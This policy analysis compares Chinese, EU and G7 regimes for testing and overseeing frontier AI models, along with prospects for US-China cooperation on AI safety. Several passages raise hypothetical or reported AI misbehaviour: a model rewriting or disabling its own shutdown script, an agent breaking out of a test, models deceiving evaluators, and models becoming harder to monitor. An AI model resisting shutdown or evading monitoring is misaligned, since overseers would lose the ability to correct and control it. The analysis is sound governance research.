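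Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs WG9. The vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national cybersecurity emergency response team CNCERT, a research institute of the police ministry and a state centre that evaluates IT security. At the first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". The priorities TC260 published four days later were more practical, covering agent safety, grading the risks of applications, assessing the maturity of companies' safety work, human-like services, guardrails and data protection. A standard on agents or guardrails could reduce some frontier risks, but none of the six priorities is a test of whether a model can escape control or help someone make a weapon.

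The amended Cybersecurity Law, passed on 28 October 2025 and in force since 1 January 2026, has not changed this much. Article 20 commits the state to support AI research, training data and computing infrastructure, and to improve ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety supervision. Huanqiu's *促进人工智能健康发展 新修改的网络安全法本月起施行* (2026) quotes the law scholar Zhao Peng, who sees the provision as a balance between development and security. The provision is in a chapter on state support for cybersecurity, and AI Safety in China concludes that it creates no new duties for developers. Still, a regulator that wants to make TC260's guidance binding can now cite a national law that calls for stronger supervision of AI.

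China's National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning agency, said on 31 July 2026 that it would speed up work on a separate AI law, according to Merits & Tree. If the law refers to national standards, TC260's documents would carry much more legal weight.

### What the AI Office can request, test and fine

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and it acts through the AI Office. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes powers that build on each other:

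1. **Requests (Article 91).** The AI Office can ask a provider for technical documents, summaries of training data, model reports and other evidence of compliance.
2. **Evaluations (Article 92).** If the documents are not enough, or if the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, warns of a systemic risk, the AI Office can test the model. It can appoint outside experts and ask for access through an interface or to the source code.
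3. **Measures (Article 93).** The AI Office can require the provider to comply, reduce a risk, restrict the model, or withdraw or recall it. If the provider offers commitments that deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.
4. **Fines (Article 101).** The maximum is €15 million or 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

A 3 percent fine for Google's parent company, Alphabet, would be more than €9 billion, by Christoph's calculation. The Commission imposes these fines itself, so a company can't benefit from a slow or understaffed national authority, as critics say has happened under the EU's data protection law. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* explains that the powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, and that the Commission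 can fine a company just for refusing to provide information.

In practice, the AI Office starts by discussing with providers how to assess and reduce risks. The European Commission document *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice". The AI Office had held such dialogues during the year before it could impose penalties, and it planned to continue or intensify them.

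The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. The Commission asked about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their safety duties. Dozens of companies received a request, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, did not tell Euractiv which ones (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*), so it is not publicly known whether any were Chinese.

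In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their recent safety incidents, asking how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The companies' answers about monitoring could affect how much weight the AI Office gives to their own safety tests.

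When the Commission began to enforce the Digital Services Act against large platforms, it opened formal proceedings against X within months but imposed no fines in the first year, so three months of questions without a fine are not evidence of a weak regulator. The EU's lack of independent information is a bigger problem. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several research and advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others argue that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

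Incident reports have the same weakness. The AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents, but the duty depends on how "serious incident" is interpreted. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* says that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a code-sharing service. OpenAI also hasn't said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason and recommends a broader interpretation.

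The AI Office has opened other channels that don't depend on a company's willingness to report. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段*, lists a complaint form anyone can use, a channel for companies that build on someone else's model, and a confidential tool for whistleblowers. The whistleblower tool is probably the most useful for frontier risks, since only a few employees may know about a dangerous test result.

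### What signing the EU Code changes

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty than other ways of showing compliance. Christoph writes that companies outside the Code can expect more requests for information and will have to give more detail. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, also expected lighter scrutiny and smaller fines for signatories. Signing doesn't protect a company that then ignores its commitments, and the maximum fine is the same for signatories and non-signatories.

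Signatories also gain some influence over how the AI Office interprets the Code, because they sit on a task force that the Office chairs. It first met at the end of January 2026. According to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model developers see EU launch task force*, its members include OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, and it deals with guidance, technical developments and research. The task force can help the AI Office keep up with the technology, but it also gives the companies regular access to their supervisor.

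The first list of signatories, published on 1 August 2025, had 26 names, according to Kroet (2025). The Commission's current list has 21 companies that signed all three chapters, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, plus xAI, which signed only the safety and security chapter. Several of the others, such as the Italian telecoms company Fastweb and the French software firm LINAGORA, are far from the frontier, so the length of the list is a poor measure of the Code's reach. The Commission says most providers of systemic-risk models have signed.

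No major Chinese developer has signed the EU Code. If Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot AI offers its models in the EU, it is in the same position as Meta, which has not signed either. Signing would add little technical work for a company that already has a framework with thresholds. A company without one would have to write one whether or not it signed, if its model carries systemic risk.

### Public self-reports under the Hiroshima Code

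Organisations in the Hiroshima reporting framework answer every question in the OECD's form and attest that the information is accurate to the best of their knowledge. The OECD publishes the whole submission and can ask for additional material that stays confidential. Organisations must report again at least every 12 months and be based in an eligible jurisdiction, a condition that matters for Chinese companies.

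The OECD Secretariat checks that the organisation is eligible, that every question is answered and that the links work. It does not assess the substance of the answers, so a complete form would pass even if it described red-teaming that never took place. Organisations that complete the process appear with their name and logo on an official list, but the OECD states that this is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the Hiroshima Code.

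The OECD can remove an organisation from the list on four grounds:

- it turns out to be based in an ineligible jurisdiction;
- it has not reported for more than a year;
- it fails to answer a request for more information in time;
- it provided inaccurate information, or acted in a way that contradicts its report.

Only the last ground concerns an organisation's actual conduct. Because the Secretariat doesn't verify submissions, it will normally learn of a false report from someone else, such as a journalist, a former employee or a regulator. The AI Office could unintentionally reveal a false report if it published findings about a company that also reports to the OECD. Even then, the company would lose only its place on a web page.

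Participation has grown slowly. The first round, which began in February 2025, produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, and the OECD analysed them in a study of how AI developers manage risks. Version 2.0 is also open to deployers and other providers, and the OECD set 1 September 2026 as the deadline for inclusion in its next review. Russo and Choi's December analysis covers 31 organisations, a modest increase but well below the number that had pledged to use the new form. Organisations can submit at any time, so more reports may follow.

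The reports are still useful to outsiders who read them critically. A customer can compare what two suppliers say about their tests, and a researcher can see which questions companies answer vaguely. In some countries, a consumer protection agency could also treat a company's false public claim about safety testing as deceptive advertising, although the Hiroshima Code gives the agency no such role.

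### Who runs the tests

CAICT, an institute under China's industry ministry, is the most prominent outside tester of Chinese models. It launched its AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024 and overhauled it on 10 February 2026. Version 2.0 adds tests for frontier safety, including self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. It also adds tests for agents and for settings such as energy, finance and transport.

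The plan is broader than the testing so far. AI Safety in China reports that the results CAICT published in 2025 covered only hallucinations and the security of coding models, and that the tests announced for the first half of 2026 included only part of the new list. The first results of 2026 covered agents on phones and other devices. The agents rarely produced harmful content, but many struggled to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks.

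Companies choose whether to take part in CAICT's assessments. For 2026 they could register products in five categories, including coding models, smartphones and platforms for building models. CAICT scheduled the tests for June and July and planned to give participants certificates afterwards. The assessments resemble a quality label more than an inspection, because they end in a certificate and a company that expects a bad result can stay away.

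CAICT also keeps most of its test results anonymous, according to ChinAI, which praises the tests themselves, including the 2025 ratings of coding models. In one case, CAICT reported that harmful output from a Chinese reasoning model rose by 200 percent under manipulative prompts, without naming the model. The industry can learn about a type of weakness from such findings, but a hospital can't use them to choose a model.

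| Procedure | Who tests | What the tests cover | If the result is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese filing | The provider or a firm it hires; officials can also try the model | Mainly content | The provider can't lawfully open the service to the public |
| CAICT assessments | CAICT, for companies that register | Selected products; frontier risks only in part so far | No certificate, and rarely any public criticism by name |
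| EU Code | The signatory and, with exceptions, independent external evaluators | Systemic risks | The signatory must reduce the risk or hold the model back |
| AI Office evaluation | The AI Office or experts it appoints | Compliance with the AI Act and systemic risks | Required changes, withdrawal or a fine |
| Hiroshima reporting | Nobody | Nothing beyond eligibility and a complete form | No consequence unless a false report comes to light |

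The AI Office has the strongest legal right to test a frontier model, but it may lack the people to use it often. Christoph describes the unit for systemic-risk models as small and the supply of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. To strengthen the office's expertise, the Commission appointed a lead scientific adviser, Professor Abate. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* places Abate's work on the safety, verification and control of AI systems at the heart of the office's mandate. One adviser can improve the design of tests but can't replace a testing team, so until the AI Office has more staff, it will depend largely on results from the companies and the evaluators they hire.

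### Whether China's system is the stricter one

China's system is stricter for public chatbots. A provider in Shanghai must pass its own assessment, submit the results and wait before it can launch, while a provider in Paris with a model of the same size can launch whenever it chooses, as long as it has met its duties under the AI Act. China also enforces its rules against far more companies. Its regulators dealt with thousands of AI products in a single campaign, while the AI Office had sent a few dozen letters by September.

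For the most capable models, however, Chinese rules don't require regular red-teaming and depend mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government", according to ChinAI's summary of an interview Zhang Linghan gave to the Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank. Zhang, who directs an institute for AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, led the drafting of one of the two best-known proposals for a Chinese AI law and has no obvious reason to make the current rules look weak.

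In China, universities and companies review the ethics of their own AI research, and outside experts join the review in high-risk cases. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* adds that the authorities have linked this review closely to algorithm filing and security assessments. But a company's ethics committee has to judge projects that its own employer wants to finish, and it may learn of a dangerous capability only if the researchers report it.

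Under TC260's 2025 guidelines on AI emergencies, companies should classify an incident as content security, data security or a cyberattack, grade it on a four-level scale, and notify regulators if it is significant. AI Safety in China gives large-scale misinformation that threatens national security as an example of the highest level. A laboratory whose model had rewritten its own shutdown script would struggle to fit this into any of the three categories, and might decide it had nothing to report, especially if nobody outside had noticed.

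Zhang Linghan co-wrote an article in *Science* with other legal scholars and employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek. They argue that Chinese regulation favours innovation because it concentrates on service providers and exempts scientific research and the open release of models. They recommend more caution for frontier models and want Chinese developers to be "more transparent and evidence-based" about their safety measures. DeepSeek has no published safety framework and did not yet meet the standard its employee endorsed.

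Supporters of the Chinese approach see the lighter treatment of research as deliberate. In an article for China Daily, Zhang Linghan calls China's method "small, fast and targeted" and says it lets rules keep pace with technology while leaving room for innovation. A regulator that can write a rule for AI companions within months may react faster than the EU, which needed a major legislative package to change its timetable. The method works best for harms that appear gradually in products and is less suitable for a capability that becomes dangerous before any product exists.

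Angela Huyue Zhang (2024) is more critical in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. She argues that the 2023 measures and local AI laws offer the Chinese public little protection and instead help the industry by conveying information and coordinating those involved. The later rules on minors and AI companions and the 2026 campaign against abuses do protect people from some harms. However, Beijing's guidance for applicants fits her view that regulation also supports the industry, and none of the later rules requires tests for frontier risks.

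Suppose a laboratory trains a model above the EU's threshold for systemic risk, uses it internally for three months and then publishes the weights without offering an online service. If it plans to release the model in the EU, it has to notify the Commission early on and assess the systemic risks before the release. In China, it would not have to file a generative AI service at any point. It might still consult officials informally, and the reported talks about restricting foreign access to the best Chinese models suggest that ministries intervene. But outsiders can't see such contacts, and a company can't know in advance what officials will require.

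China therefore has stricter rules on what the public can use, but the EU requires the most advanced developers to examine more. The EU's advantage is still mostly legal, because the AI Office has asked questions but nobody outside it knows how it would react to an unconvincing answer about loss of control. Extending China's national standard to cover dangerous capabilities would close only part of the gap, because developers that publish weights without offering a public service would still not have to file anything.

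### How independent the regulators are

The CAC has considerable independence from the companies it supervises, as its power to keep their products off the market shows, but not from political leaders. It is also the office of a Communist Party commission, and one of its tasks is to protect the Party's control of information. Users who want accurate answers about politics therefore can't expect it to be neutral. The interests of the Party and the public are much closer on cyberattacks and fraud, where political backing can make the CAC more effective.

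The bodies that set standards and test models have closer ties to the industry. Zhou Bowen leads WG9, the TC260 working group, and also runs a laboratory that trains models and co-wrote the Shanghai framework. He understands frontier risks, but his role also means that a developer helps set the tests for developers. Wei Kai, one of the vice-chairs, comes from CAICT, which tests models, issues certificates and works with the AI Industry Alliance to recruit participants. The ministry that oversees CAICT is also responsible for the industry's growth. If CAICT named the models that failed its tests, readers could better judge whether these ties affect its work.

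The AI Office has its own conflicts of interest because it is part of the Commission, not a separate agency. It promotes AI innovation as well as enforcing the AI Act, and it reported on both to an advisory forum in November. The Commission also has to deal with the US government, which accused it of forcing American companies to sign the Code. Commissioners will know that a large fine for an American developer would affect trade.

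Some safeguards limit these pressures. The Scientific Panel can warn of a systemic risk without waiting for the Commission to ask, and a company can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice. The court protects companies against excessive enforcement but does little about a regulator that acts too rarely, where money and staff may matter more. The advocacy group Pour Demain, whose report Christoph cites, found the AI Office's planned resources inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

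## Prospects for interoperability between the blocs

A Chinese company that has filed its chatbot with the CAC still has to meet every duty under the AI Act before it can offer the underlying model in the EU. A European company with a flawless model report would have to go through the Chinese filing like anyone else. Yet both may have run similar tests for cyberattacks or help with weapons, and repeating such tests costs time and money. How much of this work could count under another regime depends on which of four levels of interoperability is meant:

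- **Common terms:** people on both sides mean the same thing by an expression such as "loss of control".
- **Common test methods:** testers on both sides would get comparable results from the same model.
- **Exchange of evidence:** authorities and companies can see and use test results or incident reports from the other side.
- **Legal recognition:** an approval under one regime has legal effect under another.

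Interoperability between the blocs could involve common terms, common test methods, exchange of evidence, or legal recognition. If a model in Shanghai disabled its own shutdown script during a test, common terms would mean that a tester in Paris also called this loss of control. Common methods would let the tester repeat the experiment and expect a similar result, and an exchange of evidence would give the tester the original records from Shanghai. Only legal recognition would let a Chinese decision about the model settle the matter under the AI Act.

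Governments don't have to work through the levels in this order. Two governments can warn each other about an accident without having agreed on how to test the model that caused it.

| Level | What exists between China and the G7 or EU | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Common terms | International standards on vocabulary; similar names for the most severe risks | A shared meaning of "safety" and an agreed definition of loss of control |
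| Common test methods | Both sides test some of the same models, each with its own tests | A joint procedure and a comparison of the results |
| Exchange of evidence | Published test reports; a US-Chinese agreement on an incident channel | A regular route between regulators; agreed triggers for an alert |
| Legal recognition | Nothing for general-purpose models | An agreement, and approvals similar enough to recognise |

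### Technical standards that both sides write

ISO and the IEC, the two main international standards bodies, have a joint committee on AI called SC 42. China's standards administration takes part alongside the national bodies of Germany, France and other European countries, and the committee held its first meeting in Beijing in 2018. Its vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, defines basic terms such as "AI system", and the European standards organisations have adopted it. ISO/IEC 42001 describes a management system in which a company assigns responsibility for AI, assesses risks, keeps records and corrects mistakes. China has adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a national standard, so auditors in China and Europe can use the same requirements.

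These standards are the most developed link between Chinese and European practice, but they cover little of what the frontier safety texts address. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 shows that a company has procedures, but not whether its model would help someone grow a pathogen. ISO also defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which in practice usually means the organisation's own objectives, such as launching a product on time. The AI Act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, which a company could fail to prevent even if it managed risks to its own objectives well.

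European standards with legal weight come from a different committee, JTC 21 of CEN and CENELEC. If a provider follows a harmonised standard (one that the Commission has requested and listed in the EU's Official Journal), the authorities presume that it complies with the parts of the AI Act that the standard covers. The Act lets providers rely on the EU Code only until such a standard exists for general-purpose models. JTC 21 can adopt ISO texts, so a Chinese proposal that succeeded in SC 42 could eventually influence how companies comply with EU law. The Commission would first have to find the text sufficient, and it has good reason to be strict because the standard would replace its own Code.

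China's main participant in SC 42 is a national committee separate from TC260, whose usual international counterpart is the ISO/IEC committee on information security. TC260's ideas about agents or models that deceive evaluators therefore don't automatically become Chinese proposals in SC 42. However, Europe's standardisation office in China has shown some interest in the framework, and European exporters would benefit if one set of tests served both markets.

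### China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes

Britain, the United States and other governments have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. In November 2024, nine countries and the EU formed an international network of them without China. Three months later, a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) on the sidelines of the AI summit in Paris and presented it as China's equivalent.

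The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is only partly comparable to other countries' AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper based on dozens of interviews, found that CnAISDA's main function was to represent China in international discussions. It did not appear to be set up to test frontier models. Like the institutes in Canada, France and India, CnAISDA was built from existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. Its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. Unlike its English name, its Chinese name puts development before safety and calls the body a research network.

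CnAISDA's leaders give it better access to the government than its modest structure suggests. They include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council. Singer and colleagues find the leaders' claim to official support credible but CnAISDA's exact relationship with the government unclear. They also suspect that Beijing backed CnAISDA more to gain a seat in global discussions than out of deep concern about AI safety. If they are right, a foreign institute that signed an agreement with CnAISDA would gain a well-connected partner for discussion, but no assurance that any Chinese developer would act on the results.

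Several members do test models, so technical cooperation could go through them instead. The US testing centre CAISI and the British AI Security Institute have already tested Chinese models, and Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested American ones, all without any agreement between the two sides. But they have no common method, because each side chose its own questions, tools and scoring. If CAISI and the Shanghai laboratory rated the same model differently, nobody could tell whether they disagreed about the model or had measured different things.

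### Rival forums and the United Nations

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China launched in July 2026, gives Beijing a forum in which neither the United States nor the EU sets the agenda. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators cited China's new AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, as a sign that Beijing was gaining the upper hand. WAICO has the same number of founding members besides China. In version 3.0 of the framework, TC260 calls for closer alignment of rules and standards through WAICO. That alignment could therefore make Chinese practice more common abroad without making it more compatible with European practice.

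The blocs' memberships overlap. Brazil co-founded WAICO and also adheres to the OECD's Recommendation on AI, which makes Brazilian organisations eligible to report under the Hiroshima framework. A Brazilian regulator that received Chinese documents from one supplier and a Hiroshima report from another would have a practical reason to work out how the two correspond. Because such countries have to buy from both sides, they may do more to establish common terms than another declaration by the great powers would.

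The United Nations is the only one of these forums to which every member of the G7, the EU and WAICO belongs. In summer 2026 it convened all 193 member states in Geneva for the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance. An independent scientific panel supplied its first report for the session. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) discusses the session alongside the G7 summit in Évian, where leaders met executives of frontier AI companies, and the Chinese conference in Shanghai. The three meetings took place within about six weeks.

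The UN's scientific panel on AI is best suited to developing common terms. The General Assembly asked it to summarise evidence without prescribing policy, much as the UN's climate panel does. If experts from China, Europe and the United States agreed on what counts as evidence that a model evades oversight, drafters everywhere could use that description in their own documents. But the panel doesn't test models for regulators, and the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance can't impose requirements on companies.

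China has long preferred to discuss AI governance through the UN. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 supported discussions under the UN about an international institution for AI. The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation that grew out of China's annual internet summit in Wuzhen, has also promoted a framework centred on the UN. China's argument is partly about fairness, because the G7 wrote the Hiroshima Code without China or most developing countries, although their citizens use the same models. Sceptics reply that 193 governments will agree on a detailed limit for weapons knowledge slowly, if at all, and that a broad text would not change China's treatment of political speech. Both arguments are reasonable. A UN text could make a smaller technical agreement more legitimate, but the people who know how to test models would still have to write that agreement elsewhere.

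### Chinese organisations and Hiroshima reporting

The OECD accepts Hiroshima reports only from organisations based in a jurisdiction that is an OECD member, belongs to the Global Partnership on AI, or adheres to the OECD's Recommendation on AI. China meets none of these conditions, so DeepSeek, Z.AI and other companies based in mainland China are not eligible. In 2019 China endorsed the G20's AI principles, which draw on the Recommendation, but this is not the same as adhering to it.

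A Chinese developer's foreign subsidiary might be eligible to submit a report to the OECD. An Alibaba company in Germany or Japan, for example, could complete the form and claim to be based in an eligible jurisdiction. Its answers would be useful only if they also covered the parent's work in China, where the training and most of the testing take place. A subsidiary set up mainly to submit a report would also risk removal from the OECD's list.

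A Chinese developer could answer the OECD questionnaire on its own website. The OECD would not list the report, but readers would lose little, since the OECD doesn't check the substance of the answers. Customers could then compare DeepSeek with Mistral or OpenAI question by question. This would also be the easiest way for a Chinese company to exchange evidence, because it needs no permission from a foreign government.

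Governments could also remove the formal barrier. China could seek to adhere to the OECD Recommendation, or the OECD could open the questionnaire to organisations from any country. Either step would be awkward because the Hiroshima Code asks organisations to respect democracy, and China has put its diplomatic effort into WAICO instead.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in September

After President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced that the United States and China would hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The first exchange took place in September as part of trade talks, and a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry confirmed it on 24 September (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

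President Xi was visiting Washington at the time, and both governments published lists of results when the visit ended. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), and the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the fact sheet's passage on AI in full. The Chinese and American passages on AI are nearly identical, with some revealing differences.

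| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange of views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general, not just for machines that outperform people at everything. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese ministry kept "AI". This difference is harmless because everyone knows which technology is meant. The governments have so far also left the meaning of "incident" open, which matters more.

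Descriptions of the channel differ on which incidents it would cover. Just before the summit, Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) described a notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security. The published texts have no such limit. By November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was speaking of serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that each side would warn the other about incidents involving its own models. The article also notes that no public statement explains who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

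Warnings about one's own models also work better for closed models than for open ones. If an American company's agent breaks out of a test, the company will probably notice first and can tell Washington. If someone in Brazil modifies a copy of a DeepSeek model and the modified copy attacks a power company in Texas, Beijing may learn of the attack after the victim does. TC260's emergency guidelines also give Chinese companies no obvious category for a model that resists shutdown.

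### What has happened since

On 10 November, Bessent told an audience in New York that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), published the next day, quotes the speech and notes that Trump had been reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Exchanging practices is a modest aim because a government can explain how it designs a test without sharing the questions or the results. This part of the plan therefore covers common methods but not yet the sharing of evidence.

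Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that they agreed to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship. Large disputes over AI chips and export controls remained, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

After the trip, Bessent reported the most specific result, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, presents this as one side's account and mentions neither a session of the dialogue nor a working incident channel. If Beijing confirms it, the understanding would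 go further than the one Presidents Biden and Xi reached in Lima in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

None of this brings the TC260 framework and the EU Code closer together. The AI Act excludes military uses, and countries can promise that an officer must approve an attack without agreeing on a common test of AI models. The agreement is evidence only that two competitors can accept a duty to warn and a limit on the use of force while they still disagree about chips, thresholds and nearly everything else. This is possible because neither promise requires them to reveal a model's abilities or slow its development.

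The EU has no part in the arrangement, and an alert sent to the United States wouldn't automatically reach it. Unlike the United States, however, the EU requires companies that offer systemic-risk models in its market, including Chinese ones, to report serious incidents under the AI Act. Because the EU relies on reports from companies and the United States on diplomats, an incident that a company hides could still be disclosed through diplomatic contacts.

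### What stands in the way of shared tests

Export controls are the oldest and most direct obstacle. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The US government therefore sees the controls partly as a safety measure, while TC260 lists such controls among the safety risks. Technical committees cannot resolve this disagreement by choosing better definitions.

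Export controls can also affect access to the models themselves. In June 2026 the Commerce Department temporarily used export rules to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5. Americans can download most leading Chinese models, but a Chinese tester who can't lawfully use an American model can't check its developer's claims. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists China's access to US models, open-source models and chip controls among the issues negotiators need to address.

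Distrust of the testers is another obstacle. CAICT has ties to China's industry ministry. Singer and colleagues point out that the same ministry's research centre, CCID, which is also a member of CnAISDA, provides testing services in the military sector. European officials would hesitate to send such partners details of a weakness in a model that hospitals use. Chinese officials have similar reasons to hesitate about CAISI, which works with US security agencies and publishes assessments of Chinese competitors. Both sides would worry more about what the tester's government might do with the results than about whether the tester is independent of the developer.

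Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the immediate problem is that, in both the United States and China, the people who can test frontier models are not the people with political authority. CAISI has voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, but it can't stop a release. In April the White House removed CAISI's new head after four days, and in June officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing evaluations for the time being. In China, at least eight ministries, agencies and military bodies have a claim to oversee AI safety, but none is clearly in charge of assessing frontier risks.

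The United States and China have already had one dialogue, in Geneva in May 2024, and it led nowhere. Analysts disagree about why. Brookings describes a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese foreign policy officials. Asia Society sees generalists in both delegations and no institution behind them that could test a model or carry out an agreement, so the channel did not survive the change of president in Washington. The second explanation is more useful for the current talks, because better-matched delegations would have had a more productive day in Geneva but nobody in either government would have been responsible for following up.

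Bureaucracy can explain an incident channel without known staff, but not the secrecy around tests, which is deliberate. Under the US executive order of June 2026, security agencies use a classified benchmark to help decide whether a model's cyber abilities are advanced enough to need special attention. They keep the threshold secret because it could reveal what the United States can do in cyberspace. The US nuclear security agency has assessed Anthropic's models in a Top Secret environment since 2024. Even without espionage, a good set of questions about biological weapons is dangerous to share, because readers can learn from it which steps are hard.

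Commentators on each side also suspect the other's motives. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times expect Washington to tighten its controls whatever the talks produce, and say this will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. The events of November give them some support. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, argues more hopefully that the two powers should work together on governance. The centre has run unofficial AI talks with Brookings since 2019, through several rounds of sanctions.

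### Proposals for joint testing

Asia Society expects a layered arrangement, rather than a treaty, to emerge over one to two years. Expert bodies would compare their evaluations, supervised by diplomats and security officials. Both sides would begin with dangers they already recognise, such as cyberattacks and the misuse of biology, and would move on to loss of control and self-improving AI only in the most optimistic case.

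CBRN weapons look like the best of these subjects to start with. Neither Washington nor Beijing wants terrorists to obtain them, and the Chinese, G7 and EU texts all list the danger. The three texts also list cyber offence, but it is harder to discuss because both governments carry out cyber operations and Washington accuses Beijing of attacks on American infrastructure. A frank discussion of what a model can break into would also reveal something about each side's cyber weapons.

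For a first joint test, the two sides could choose an open-weight model that both can download, run their existing tests on it and compare the scores. Neither side would have to share its test questions at first. If the results differed, they could look for the cause in the prompts, the number of attempts, the software around the model or the way testers marked the answers. The exercise would cost little and would show whether a "high" biological risk rating in Shanghai means roughly the same as one in Washington or Brussels.

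Chemistry offers a precedent. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons sends identical samples to laboratories around the world, including in China, the United States and Europe, and a laboratory has to analyse them well to keep its official designation. Governments don't have to trust one another's scientists in general, because the results show which laboratories are competent. A similar scheme for AI could plant known, harmless abilities in a model and check which testers find them. This would address doubts about the quality of testing, but not the fear that a partner might misuse what it learns.

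Shared thresholds would be more ambitious. The American cyber threshold is secret, signatories of the EU Code set their own tiers, and TC260 grades how a model is used more than the model itself. The Shanghai framework's red lines come closest to a text that technical people on both sides could discuss. Negotiators would probably make more progress by describing an outcome to prevent than by setting a numerical limit on test scores. They might agree, for example, that nobody should publish the weights of a model that lets a person without training produce a nerve agent. Each regime could then choose its own tests for that outcome. This leaves room for lax testing, but a numerical limit would be out of date within months and would give developers a reason to train for the test.

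Regular talks may have some value even before there are results to exchange. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency forces them to. Officials who have worked through a simulated incident together are more likely to know whom to call and what the other side means by "contained".

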